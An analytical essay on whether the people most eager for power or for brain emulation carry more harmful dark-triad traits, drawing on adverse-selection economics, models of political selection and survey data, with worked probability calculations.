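# Adverse selection among people who seek power or volunteer for brain emulation

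## The worry and the argument behind it

Economists call it adverse selection when the people who come forward are worse than those who stay away, on a quality that the chooser cannot easily see. Health insurance is the usual example, because people who expect to fall ill have the most reason to buy it and the insurer cannot easily tell them from the rest. Some writers on advanced technology fear that, similarly, the people most eager to hold vast power are worse suited to it than people in general. Their fear covers politicians, chief executives, and people who might one day volunteer to have their brains copied onto computers.

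Adverse selection is one form of self-selection. Whenever people decide whether to enter a pool, those who enter come to differ from those who don't, much as the runners in a city marathon are fitter than the city's other residents. Self-selection can also be advantageous. If honest people are the ones who apply for a job that needs honesty, the employer does better with volunteers than with people picked at random. Whether selection is adverse or advantageous among people who seek power is a factual question, and the answer may differ from one kind of power to another.

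### Why the first emulated people could be powerful

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is the hypothetical copying of a particular brain in enough detail that a computer could reproduce its workings. In one imagined version, technicians freeze a brain, slice it thinly, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a program that simulates neurons. The original brain does not survive. If the procedure works, the program has the person's memories, skills and values and acts as that person would. Philosophers dispute whether it would be conscious or would be the same person. The dispute matters little here, because the program would affect the world as that person would either way.

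Nobody can yet emulate a human brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists three capabilities that emulation needs: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running the resulting model with some form of body to control. All three have advanced a good deal since 2008. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans* now reproduce specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly, whose brain is far simpler than a human's, reproduce known dynamics of its circuits. But as of the report, no method had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any organism at once with enough resolution to distinguish single cells and single electrical spikes, and most wiring maps lacked the molecular detail that modellers want.

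Most of the worry stems from the fact that an emulated mind would be software. Once one emulation exists, a second costs little more than the hardware to run it on, so one person could become a workforce of thousands with the same skills and aims. Emulations would also think faster on faster hardware. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would experience a year in under nine hours. It would not age, and a backup could replace it after an accident. It could also test changes to its mind on a copy and delete the copy if they went badly. It is uncertain how far such changes would get, because human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify.

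Whoever came first would have these advantages alone for a while. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the consequences in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on one of the book's chapters, summarises his point that emulations would lengthen the lead of the group that developed them, perhaps by enough to let it build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with little disturbance from others.

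### How the worry developed

Bostrom had described the danger twelve years earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He imagined that uploads arrive before human-level AI, and that an upload improves its own intelligence, which makes it better at finding further improvements. If this happens suddenly, one upload reaches superhuman intelligence while everybody else stays roughly where they were, and it may then prevent anyone else from uploading. The future comes to reflect the preferences of one "egoistical upload", and humanity realises only a small part of what was possible. In this scenario, even an upload with ordinary human selfishness would be dangerous, because nobody could restrain it. Bostrom's assumption that uploads would come first now looks doubtful, since AI has advanced much further since 2002 than brain emulation has.

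In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated uploading partly as an opportunity. Engineers who despair of designing good motives from scratch could instead enhance the abilities of a system that already has acceptable ones, such as a human being. He called this augmentation. He doubted that anyone could guarantee the result, because an imperfect copy might keep a person's intellect but lose parts of their personality, and because human motives might not survive a large increase in intelligence.

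The philosopher John Danaher, commenting on that chapter in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), wrote that enhancement may exaggerate the flaws a person already has. He thought it might be wonderful to augment a Florence Nightingale but nightmarish to augment a Hitler, and that even a benevolent person might become so relentlessly rational that they conclude humanity would be better off not existing. The notes in *Superintelligence 27* raise a broader doubt about people in general. One supposed benefit of emulations is that they would inherit human values, but humans are often not very nice, and it is unclear that anyone should want human nature as a template.

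In 2015, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy applied the question to a team rather than one person. If uploading came before AI, a group of researchers could have themselves emulated and run at great speed. They would have much more time to think about how to make AI safe, and might not have to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. That head start would also give them tremendous power, so they would need to be extremely trustworthy.

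We can't tell much from this about who the first people would be. That question is central to Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), which starts from Hitler, Mao and Stalin and the personality traits they seem to have shared. Psychologists group the best known of these traits as the dark triad. Machiavellianism combines calculated self-interest and manipulation with a cynical view of others. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a need for admiration and a feeling of entitlement. Psychopathy is callousness and lack of remorse, which researchers usually measure together with boldness, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct. Althaus and Baumann use the dark tetrad, which adds sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering.

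The traits overlap, so someone high on one of them is more likely than most people to be high on the others. They also vary in degree across the general population. Many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's minor embarrassments, but very few would kill old friends to secure their position. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" only for people in the second group, who have at least some of the traits to a very high degree.

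Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people often rise to power, and might even be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Their short passage on emulation borrows a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), in which emulations outcompete biological humans and so shape the economy and politics of the future. They think it crucial to screen candidates for uploading, above all the first ones, because a malevolent person copied at the start could be disastrous for everything that follows. They also see an opportunity, because a population of minds that all descend from a few chosen people could contain much less malevolence than humanity does now.

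They do not claim that volunteers for emulation would be worse than other people. Their case for screening would hold even if the volunteers were ordinary, since any large ordinary group contains a few people whom nobody should copy a million times. They also concede that screening the first emulations might not be enough, because competition could change the mix later. Hanson has described how a second round of self-selection might begin after the screening. Employers would copy the emulations who work well and agree to copying, so the population would fill up with minds that do not object to being copied, or to being deleted so long as another copy remains.

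Some opponents of emulation research have a different objection. The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an uploaded human would carry large risks, but argues that the main harm would come earlier. It argues that researchers must produce partial emulations before they can produce a whole one, and that partial emulations would give dangerous capabilities to people building AI.

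### The argument in three premises

The pieces of a single argument lie scattered across these writings. In order, they are:

1. People with harmful traits want great power, or emulation, more than other people do.
2. The process that picks among the candidates fails to remove them, or favours them.
3. Vast capability makes those traits much more harmful.

Therefore, the people who gain vast capability will be worse than people chosen at random, and the difference will matter a great deal.

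The argument uses random selection as its baseline. Althaus and Baumann note in a footnote that if a country filled its offices by lot or by inheritance, its rulers would be exactly as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. Whether leaders are better or worse than this baseline depends on how they are selected as well as on who seeks office. Careful vetting could produce good leaders from an unattractive pool of candidates, and fierce competition that rewards ruthlessness could produce bad ones from a pool of ordinary people.

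Someone who accepts the claim about capability but rejects the other two still has Bostrom's 2002 worry that one unchecked person of any kind is dangerous. A lottery would not solve that problem. The remedy would be to prevent any single person from having so much power, or to check whoever holds it.

The link between wanting power and having harmful traits is partly true by definition. Althaus and Baumann include an obsession with power or wealth in their description of Machiavellianism, and an obsession with fame or power in their description of narcissism. A questionnaire built on such descriptions will find that high scorers want power, because wanting power raises the score. The worry depends on the further claim that callous and deceitful people seek power more than others do, and an ambitious person who is neither callous nor deceitful is not evidence for that claim.

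Wanting to be emulated is also different from wanting power. A person might volunteer because they fear death, are curious, or are already dying. There is little direct evidence, and the closest is survey research linking Machiavellianism to approval of mind uploading.

Althaus and Baumann say more about the selection process, and much of it concerns detection. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Winston Churchill said that poor Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Harry Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann allow that some of these statements may have been diplomacy more than belief, but they also list many famous intellectuals who admired dictators and had no alliance to protect.

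Tests do not obviously help, because most measures of dark traits are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. The standard instrument for psychopathy, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), is a 20-item rating by a trained assessor. One group of items covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, quick anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are cruel but patient, scoring high on the first group and low on the second. Such people have no reason to see a therapist and seldom go to prison, so they rarely turn up in the samples that psychologists study. This makes the problem very hard to measure, and it also affects the much-quoted figures for psychopaths among executives. It also allows people who already believe the worry to explain away any study that finds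 few such people in positions of power.

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop measures that are hard to fool. They suggest reports from former colleagues, thorough background checks and, much further off, brain imaging that could show whether someone enjoys seeing pain. They acknowledge that charming people fool their colleagues too, that a government could brand its opponents as psychopaths, and that any imperfect test will flag some harmless people and miss some dangerous ones.

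Selection does sometimes screen out untrustworthy people, though. Applicants for a top-secret clearance already submit to interviews with their former spouses and neighbours and to reviews of their psychiatric records, because the stakes seem to justify the intrusion. Althaus and Baumann think it plausible that democracies select for more trustworthy leaders than other systems do. They also consider some rulers who emerged from rather autocratic regimes relatively benevolent, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain. In revolutions and lawless periods, however, people who are reluctant to murder or betray are at a considerable disadvantage. Because selection processes differ, the premise may well hold in some places and fail in others.

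The remaining premise is about what such people could do with advanced technology. People high in dark traits take more risks, so Althaus and Baumann expect them to ignore warning signs in a project to build powerful AI. Such people are probably also more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargains, which makes a conflict more likely to escalate. A sadist with advanced technology could cause more suffering than any torturer has so far. A dictator who could upload might never die, whereas every dictator's rule has so far ended at death, if not before.

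Copying would also remove a limit on a ruler's power. A dictator today depends on officers and clerks who could refuse an order, but one who could staff the ministries with copies of himself would need far fewer of them. The risk depends heavily on how concentrated this capability is. If ten thousand different people became emulations in the same year, they could restrain one another to some extent, and one bad character among them would matter less than in Bostrom's story of a lone upload.

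The historical evidence for this premise is weaker than the examples of dictators suggest. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broad dangers such as war, extremism and failing institutions "fairly weak", and say they are "only somewhat confident" in the connection. It is hard to judge the personality of a dead ruler. Historians may also look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good, which would create a spurious correlation. Althaus and Baumann also grant that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than the personalities of individuals.

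On the last point, they reply that Nikita Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did much less harm, so the person in charge seems to make some difference, at least in an autocracy. A small sample is enough to persuade me that Stalin was worse than Gorbachev, but three Soviet leaders who ruled in very different decades cannot show how much of the difference was due to character.

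### What "ill-suited" can mean

A person can be unfit for vast power without being malevolent. Overconfidence is the most common reason, and most people have some of it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom cites findings that about three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, and that 94 percent of sociologists in one survey thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. These people had no special desire for power. If the people who volunteer for great responsibility are those most confident that they could handle it, they may be even more overconfident, however kind they are.

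Fanaticism is another. Bostrom wrote in the same paper that a few people in control of the first superintelligence could form a stable world government on mistaken religious or ethical convictions and keep humanity from reaching most of its potential. Its founders might be sincere and generous but wrong, and no one could correct them. Danaher's benevolent person who reasons their way to human extinction belongs here too, as does poor judgement. Althaus and Baumann grant that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate rather than from malevolent intent.

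These failings partly overlap with the dark traits. Narcissism and Machiavellianism seem to go with overconfidence, and several studies that Althaus and Baumann cite link dark traits to political extremism and support for violence. But the overlap is loose, and a gentle zealot would easily pass a screening test for the dark triad.

Most of the available evidence nevertheless concerns dark traits, because psychologists have scales for them and have given those scales to many people. There is no comparable research on whether someone would use enormous power wisely. A finding that power-seekers are no more callous than other people would therefore remove one reason for alarm, but it would not show whether they have good judgement.

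## How self-selection changes a pool of candidates

The standard model of adverse selection comes from Akerlof's (1970) paper on the used-car market, *The Market for "Lemons"*. Someone who has owned a car for a while knows whether it is good, but buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so both kinds sell at the same price. Because that price is too low for a good car and too high for a lemon, people with good cars tend to keep them and people with lemons tend to sell.

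In Akerlof's numerical example, self-selection eliminates trade entirely. The quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. A buyer values that at 0.75 and won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.6, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.3, and a buyer values that at 0.45. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold.

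Insurance can fail in the same way, because each rise in the premium drives away the healthiest remaining customers. Akerlof thought this explained why Americans over 65 found it so hard to buy medical insurance. In a 1956 survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital cover, compared with 31 percent of people over 65. According to a textbook he quotes, insurers also take a second look at anyone who asks for accident or health insurance before an agent has approached them. People who distrust anyone who asks for power reason in much the same way.

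Candidates for power are like sellers of used cars: they know more about their own character than the people choosing them do, and they decide for themselves whether to come forward. In Akerlof's market, bad cars lower the price, so owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, which lowers the price again. Candidates have no such price, so an honest volunteer for emulation has no similar reason to withdraw when dishonest people apply. The pool might be worse than average, but it would not keep getting worse until only the worst candidates were left.

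A car's defects are also the owner's reason for selling it. Nothing so direct links a bad character to a desire for power.

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as ways markets cope with hidden quality. These remedies only partly apply here. A guarantee works because the seller bears the loss if the product fails, but it may be impossible to hold a person with vast power accountable by the time their failure becomes apparent. Licensing is more promising because it happens before the person gains power.

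### Who stands for office

Economists who study politicians replace the price in Akerlof's model with the costs and rewards of office. In Caselli and Morelli's *Bad politicians* (2004), competent people give up more by entering politics because they earn more in private life. All voters prefer competent candidates, but they see only an imperfect signal of competence, and some incompetent people campaign well enough to pass as competent. A citizen runs if the chance of winning, multiplied by the difference between the value of office and their private income, is at least equal to the cost of campaigning.

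Suppose that office is worth 12, a campaign costs 2, and a convincing candidate has an even chance of winning. A competent person who earns 10 in private life expects to gain 1 from running, which is less than the campaign costs. An incompetent but convincing person who earns 6 expects to gain 3, so they run. If office were worth 16, the competent person would expect to gain 3 and would run too.

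In this model, giving voters better information about the candidates helps, but it isn't enough to prevent the bad outcome. Even if voters could see everyone's competence perfectly, they could elect only people who stood, and competent people do not stand when the rewards of office are too low. Any plan that relies on screening has the same limit, because even a perfect test that rejects every bad applicant can leave nobody to appoint.

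Caselli and Morelli applied the same reasoning to honesty in a 2001 working paper. Dishonest people get more out of office because they steal or take bribes, so they will run when honest people would not. If the legitimate rewards are low enough, nobody who is both honest and competent runs, and voters must choose between honest candidates who are incompetent and competent ones who are dishonest.

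Caselli and Morelli also describe how the social standing of politicians can work rather like Akerlof's price. Social standing is part of the reward of office, and bad politicians lower it for all politicians. As it falls, more good people avoid office, which lowers it further. Two countries with the same population and the same laws could therefore end up with politicians of very different quality. Bad incumbents might also keep the rewards low to discourage better rivals. Something similar could happen with emulation if the first volunteers had such a poor reputation that decent people did not want to be associated with them, but that is speculation.

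*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2016) found that more competent people go into Swedish municipal politics, the reverse of what the model predicts. The model describes one pressure on the pool of candidates, and other pressures can outweigh it.

Besley's *Paying Politicians* sets out a related model that makes the effect on the pool easy to calculate. Some potential politicians want what the voters want, while others gain privately from acting against the voters, for instance by taking bribes. Both groups value the pay and prestige of office, but the second also values the private gains, so its members will give up better jobs to hold office.

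Suppose 20 percent of the population would abuse office, and office is worth 100 to an honest person but 150 to a dishonest one because of private gains. If outside incomes are spread evenly over the same range in both groups, dishonest people are 1.5 times as likely to come forward, and they make up 27 percent of the pool. If pay rises by 100, office is worth 200 to the honest and 250 to the dishonest. Dishonest people are then only 1.25 times as likely to come forward, and their share of the pool falls to 24 percent. Higher pay improves the pool because private gains become a smaller part of what attracts dishonest people.

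The effect reverses if honest people get something from office that dishonest people do not. Besley (2005) argues in *Political Selection* that institutions systematically influence who rises to power. Nannicini (2015) condenses the theory into four ratios in *The Elusive Quest for Good Politicians*. The share of bad politicians increases as any of these ratios grows. One divides what bad people get from office (private gains plus pay) by what good people get (the satisfaction of public service plus pay). The others compare the two groups' opportunities outside politics, chances of election and chances of re-election.

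If public service is worth 100 to good people, private gains are worth 50 to bad people, and the pay is 100, the job is worth 150 to bad people and 200 to good people, a ratio of 0.75. Bad people are less eager for the job, so selection is advantageous. Raising the pay by 100 changes the ratio to 250 to 300, or 0.83, so the pool gets slightly worse. Because pay appeals equally to both groups, raising it moves the ratio closer to one, whether it started above or below. Besley recognises this in *Paying Politicians* and concludes that, where public spirit is strong enough, there could be a case for amateur politicians with as little pay as possible.

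Some motives for emulation would, like pay, attract people regardless of their character. Someone with a terminal illness has little to lose by volunteering, so a pool made up mostly of dying people would probably resemble the general population more closely than a pool of people who wanted to run the world.

*Candidates, Character, and Corruption* (Bernheim and Kartik, 2010) treats honesty and public spirit as separate traits. In its model, dishonest people always have more to gain from office, because interest groups pay them. Selfish people value the salary and the bribes, while very public-spirited people want to govern well and keep worse people out. People with moderate public spirit have the least reason to run. The people most eager to run are therefore as dishonest as possible and either as selfish or as public-spirited as possible. Most people can probably think of a politician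 of the second type, who took money and also cared sincerely about the public.

The wish to keep worse people out also limits how bad the pool can get. Bernheim and Kartik find that, for a given number of candidates, quality tends to be mediocre, because others are content to leave the job to very good candidates, and someone better steps in when the candidates are very bad. This doesn't happen with used cars, because no one sells a good car to improve the market.

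Dal Bó and Finan (2018), in *Progress and Perspectives in the Study of Political Selection*, trace much of the disagreement between such models to how the cost of running for office varies with a candidate's quality. If running costs everyone the same and voters can see who is better, the better people enter because they are more likely to win. If the cost rises steeply with quality, as it does when able people must give up large incomes, the worse people enter. Dal Bó and Finan think honesty arguably fits the first case, since honest people do not obviously earn more in private life. But honest candidates have this advantage only if voters can see that they are honest.

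### When the better people come forward

Insurance provides both the textbook cases of adverse selection and the best evidence that selection can instead favor lower-risk people. Standard theory predicts that insured people will be riskier than uninsured people. In 1999, John Cawley and Tomas Philipson found that Americans who bought life insurance had a lower death rate than those who did not, even after allowing for smoking and income. Studies of car insurance in France and Japan found no link between risk and cover.

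The usual explanation is that people differ in caution as well as in risk. De Meza and Webb (2001), in *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*, describe risk-tolerant people who take few precautions and tend not to buy insurance. Cautious people buy insurance and also take more care to avoid accidents. David Hemenway called this idea "propitious selection" in 1990, as *Does Propitious Selection Explain Why Riskier People Buy Less Insurance?* recounts.

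Marginal Revolution's *Advantageous Selection* (2026) uses seat belts as an example. A driver without one has more to fear from a crash and so, other things equal, should drive more carefully. But people who don't wear seat belts are probably less concerned about safety in general, and the post concludes that this second effect is stronger.

Both kinds of selection can operate in one market, as Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found in their 2006 study of long-term-care insurance in the United States. Some people bought insurance because they had private reasons to expect that they would need a nursing home. Others bought it because they were cautious, and cautious people were less likely to need one. The two effects roughly cancelled, so the insured were no more likely than the uninsured to enter a nursing home. Comparing only the overall rates would therefore not have revealed either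 kind of selection.

Whether a trait helps or harms also depends on what the chooser wants. A cautious person who lives to 95 is profitable for a life insurer but expensive for a company that must pay them a pension until death.

Advantageous selection arises in insurance because the product attracts cautious people, so the result cannot be assumed to hold for power. Early brain emulation would attract people willing to let someone destroy their brain in an unproven procedure, and election campaigns also involve a good deal of risk. If dark traits go with risk-taking, as Althaus and Baumann say they do, selection by attitude to risk would make these pools worse. But a sense of duty could also lead people to accept a frightening job, and then the volunteers would include unusually conscientious people. In theory, self-selection could make a pool either better or worse.

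### A trait that people have or lack

Suppose that a share *p* of the population has some harmful trait, and that people who have it are *k* times as likely to come forward as people who don't. The share of the pool with the trait is then

share = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

A prevalence (*p*) of 1.2 percent is within the range of published estimates for psychopathy. At that prevalence, a population of 100,000 contains 1,200 people with the trait and 98,800 without it. If 1 percent of those without it volunteer, and those with it volunteer at three times that rate (*k* = 3), the pool contains 988 people without the trait and 36 with it. People with the trait then make up 3.5 percent of the pool. The 1 percent is arbitrary and doesn't affect this share, because it cancels out when the ratio between the two rates is fixed.

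The trait is almost three times as common in the pool as outside it, but more than 96 percent of the volunteers still do not have it. If people with the trait were 10 times as likely as others to volunteer (*k* = 10), they would make up about 11 percent of the pool. Because the trait is rare, they would have to be about 82 times as likely to volunteer before they made up half the pool.

Besley's calculation about pay uses the same formula, with *p* as the share of people who would abuse office and *k* as the ratio of the values the two groups place on holding office. When *k* is below 1, people with the trait stay away more than others do, and the formula describes advantageous selection.

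### A trait that varies by degree

Dark traits mostly vary by degree, so it is more realistic to give everyone a score. Suppose the trait and the eagerness to come forward both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a correlation of *r* between them. If *r* is 0, eagerness doesn't help predict someone's trait score, and if *r* is 1, it predicts the score exactly. When only the most eager 1 percent are admitted and *r* is 0, 1 percent of them are also in the top 1 percent on the trait, the same share as in the population.

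For other correlations, measure both scores in standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and on a bell curve the top 1 percent begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The people beyond that line on eagerness average 2.67. At a given level of eagerness *e*, trait scores centre on *r* times *e*, with a spread of √(1 − *r*²). The chance that such a person is in the top 1 percent on the trait is therefore

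1 − Φ((2.33 − *re*) / √(1 − *r*²))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*.

With *r* at 0.18, an applicant of average eagerness for this pool has an expected trait score of 0.18 × 2.67, or 0.48. The cutoff for the top 1 percent is 1.85 higher. Dividing that gap by the spread of 0.98 gives 1.88, and about 3 percent of a bell curve lies beyond 1.88. The exact calculation, which averages over everyone in the pool, also gives 3.0 percent.

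A survey found a correlation of about 0.18 between Machiavellianism and approval of mind uploading. The table gives results for that value and three others.

| Correlation between trait and eagerness | Average trait score of the most eager 1 percent, in standard deviations | Share of them in the top 1 percent on the trait | Chance that a group of ten includes at least one such person |
|---|---|---|---|
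| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.9% | 18% |
| 0.18 | 0.48 | 3.0% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 5.6% | 44% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. If 3.05 percent of the pool are in the top 1 percent on the trait, the chance that one randomly drawn member is not is 0.9695. The chance that none of ten randomly drawn members is in the top 1 percent is 0.9695 to the tenth power, or 0.73, so the chance of drawing at least one who is in it is 27 percent.

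A correlation of 0.18 is weak. Eagerness accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the trait (0.18 squared is 0.03). A random person from the most eager 1 percent would have a higher trait score than a random person from the general population about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no link. Anyone who inferred a person's character from their eagerness would therefore often be wrong.

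The effect is larger at the extremes. At the same correlation, people in the top tenth on the trait are about twice as common in the pool as in the population, people in the top hundredth three times as common, and people in the top thousandth four times. Because a bell curve thins out so quickly, moving the whole curve slightly to the right barely changes the number of people near the middle but multiplies the small number far out on the edge. If harm grows steadily with the trait, a weak correlation matters through its effect on the average, which has moved by about half a standard deviation. If nearly all the harm comes from a few extreme people, as Althaus and Baumann fear, the threefold and fourfold increases matter more.

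The effect also depends on how strictly eagerness determines entry. If the most eager tenth of the population got in, about 2.1 percent of entrants would come from the top 1 percent on the trait, compared with about 3.0 percent if only the most eager hundredth got in. A project that took only the few keenest volunteers from a large country would select much more strictly than either.

Group size can matter as much as self-selection. Ten people from the eager pool are about as likely to include somebody from the top 1 percent as thirty-one people picked at random. A random group of a hundred has a 63 percent chance of including such a person.

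### Several filters in a row

People rarely gain power by volunteering alone. They might join a party, win its nomination and then win an election, and each stage may favour or disfavour people with the trait. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the number of people with the trait for each person without it, because each stage multiplies the odds by its own *k*.

With a base rate of 1.2 percent and a *k* of 3, one filter produces a pool in which 3.5 percent have the trait. A second filter of the same strength raises the share to about 10 percent, and a third to about 25 percent. A rare trait can therefore become common even if no single stage looks alarming. A filter of equal strength in the other direction can cancel the effect of one stage. If people with the trait are a third as likely as others to pass the second stage, the share returns to 1.2 percent.

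Even imperfect screening could help. A test that failed 90 percent of people with the trait, but wrongly failed 20 percent of everyone else, would reduce the share with the trait from 3.5 percent to less than half of 1 percent among those who pass. The people it wrongly rejected would have a fair complaint, but a project with plenty of volunteers could replace them.

Multiplying the effects of successive filters assumes that each filter works as well on the people who passed the last one as it would have on the original population, which may not be true. People with the trait who pass one interview are probably the better liars among them, so a second interview would catch a smaller share. A different kind of check, such as talking to former colleagues, would catch more. Filters that favour the trait may also add less when they follow similar ones. If a party has already chosen its candidates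 for charm, they may differ too little in charm for an election that rewards it to have much further effect.

### What could break the model

The weakest assumption is that the correlation stays the same at the extremes. A survey of a few hundred people includes only a few from the top 1 percent on any trait, so its correlation mostly reflects differences among ordinary people. The most callous people might be far keener on power than the trend suggests, or no keener than moderately callous people. The calculation for the top thousandth depends most on this assumption.

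The relationship between a trait and eagerness to be a candidate may not be a straight line. In Bernheim and Kartik's model, the most selfish and the most public-spirited citizens are both keen to run, while those in between are not. The correlation between public spirit and eagerness might then be close to zero, even though both extremes were heavily overrepresented among the candidates. A correlation near zero is reassuring only if the link is about equally weak at every level of the trait.

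Measurement can bias the figure in either direction. Noise in questionnaire answers makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If 70 percent of the variation in each score is real and the rest is noise, an observed correlation of 0.18 corresponds to a true one of about 0.26, and the share of the pool in the top 1 percent on the trait rises from 3.0 to about 4.5 percent. But approving of something in a survey is not the same as doing it. If approval correlates at 0.5 with actual volunteering, and the trait affects volunteering only through approval, the correlation falls from 0.18 to 0.09 and the share falls to about 1.8 percent. Both corrections are reasonable, but the second seems to me at least as important here because nobody can yet volunteer for brain emulation.

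Who enters the pool depends on eagerness, but also on money, health, connections, and whether people have heard that a project exists. If these other factors matter a great deal and are unrelated to character, the pool will look more like the general population. Any that are related to character also change the relevant baseline. For example, anyone assessing candidates for a project that recruited only among rich technology founders should start with the base rate among founders, whatever that is, and then consider which founders are most eager.

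The figures for groups of ten assume that members join independently. Real groups often form when people recruit their friends. If callous people prefer callous company, the chance that a group contains anyone from the top 1 percent on the trait would fall below 27 percent, but groups that contain one such person would more often contain several. The worst groups would then be more dangerous, because their members would have less reason to restrain one another.

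## Wanting power and getting it

How much self-selection worsens a pool of power-seekers depends on how closely harmful traits are associated with wanting power, and people want power for different reasons. Some enjoy controlling others, and some want respect. A nurse may apply to run a ward because she can see how to run it better, and a campaigner who dislikes office may seek it because only a minister can change the law. People with any of these motives can apply for the same job, and most will talk about the job and the cause in the interview.

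### Why people want power

The psychologist David McClelland argued that there are two kinds of power motive. People with a personal power motive want to win and to have others submit, while people with a socialised power motive want influence to serve a group or a purpose. The wish for control fits the personal motive, and the wishes to do a job well or to advance a cause mostly fit the socialised one. The wish for respect can go with either.

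Researchers long paid more attention to the harmful side of the power motive. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* reviews findings that people with a strong power motive took more risks in gambling, made more autocratic business decisions and kept more for themselves when dividing money with other players. But the paper also reports that arousing the motive can make people more generous, depending on whether other people are present. That makes sense if power-motivated people care a great deal about their reputation, since generosity improves a reputation only when somebody knows about it.

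A person with a socialised power motive can still be dangerous. The sincere fanatic whom Bostrom feared wants power for the good of humanity, so under McClelland's distinction his motive would count as socialised, the more reassuring kind.

Researchers who study social rank also distinguish dominance from prestige. Dominant people influence others through coercion, while people with prestige have influence because others admire them and freely defer to them. This distinction concerns how people gain rank, whereas McClelland's concerns what they want it for. A charity director may bully the staff for a good cause, and a vain actor may seek applause without giving anyone orders. *Cheating at the Top* reports that dominance as a personality trait explained dishonesty more consistently than holding power did, which suggests that wanting control is the more worrying sign. People who want prestige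 need the good opinion of others, which restrains them as long as others are free to withdraw it.

The proportion of candidates with each of these motives depends on the job. A job with a grand title and a large staff will attract more people who want respect or control than a job doing tedious work for somebody else's benefit. So even if callous people crave control more than others do, they might be rare among applicants for a job that offers little of it.

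### What people high in dark traits want

The best recent evidence is about the desire for respect and comes from *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (Mahadevan and Jordan, 2025), which reports two online studies with a total of 591 American adults. Participants rated ten statements about wanting status (respect and admiration) and ten matching statements about wanting inclusion (being liked and accepted). They also completed questionnaires on the dark triad.

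People who scored higher on each dark trait tended to want status more. In the first study, with 281 participants, the desire for status correlated at 0.51 with narcissism, 0.30 with psychopathy and 0.19 with Machiavellianism. In the second, which had 310 participants and used newer questionnaires, the correlations were 0.55, 0.29 and 0.38, in the same order.

Most people who want status also want others to like them, so Mahadevan and Jordan then held the wish for inclusion constant, in effect comparing people who cared equally about being liked. In the first study, each extra standard deviation in the wish for status went with an extra 0.51 standard deviations of narcissism, 0.29 of psychopathy and 0.20 of Machiavellianism. In the second study, the figures were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.57. With the wish for status held constant, the wish for inclusion had no positive link with any of these three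 dark traits.

The figure for Machiavellianism in the second study rises from 0.38 to 0.57 because Machiavellian people wanted status without any extra wish for affection, whereas people who want a lot of status usually want a lot of affection too. The higher figure is informative about their motives, but the plain correlation of 0.38 is the better guide to who would be in a pool of candidates, because a job that attracts status-seekers attracts them however much affection they want.

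Each dark trait also mixes qualities that would alarm a selection panel with qualities that would please it. People score higher on Machiavellianism if they agree that others look to them to get the job done, and higher on psychopathy if they say they fear far fewer things than most people. In their second study, Mahadevan and Jordan therefore split the traits into facets. Narcissistic admiration, Machiavellian agency and psychopathic boldness involve being confident and outgoing. Rivalry, antagonism and meanness involve hostility, including enjoying other people's inferiority and not minding their pain. Planfulness and disinhibition concern self-control.

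| Facet | Correlation with wanting status | Link with wanting status, wish for inclusion held constant | Correlation with feeling respected | Correlation with assertive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration (narcissism) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Agency (Machiavellianism) | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Boldness (psychopathy) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Rivalry (narcissism) | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
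| Antagonism (Machiavellianism) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Meanness (psychopathy) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Planfulness (Machiavellianism) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Disinhibition (psychopathy) | 0.18 | 0.10 | −0.19 | −0.06 |

The desire for status is linked mostly to the confident facets, but also to the hostile ones. This matters for the first premise, which would be trivial if only confident people wanted status. At a correlation of 0.18, people in the top 1 percent on meanness would be about three times as common among the most status-hungry 1 percent as in the general population. At the correlation of 0.30 that Mahadevan and Jordan found for rivalry, people in the top 1 percent on that facet would be between five and six times as common. Almost everyone in the most status-hungry 1 percent would still fall outside the top 1 percent on either facet.

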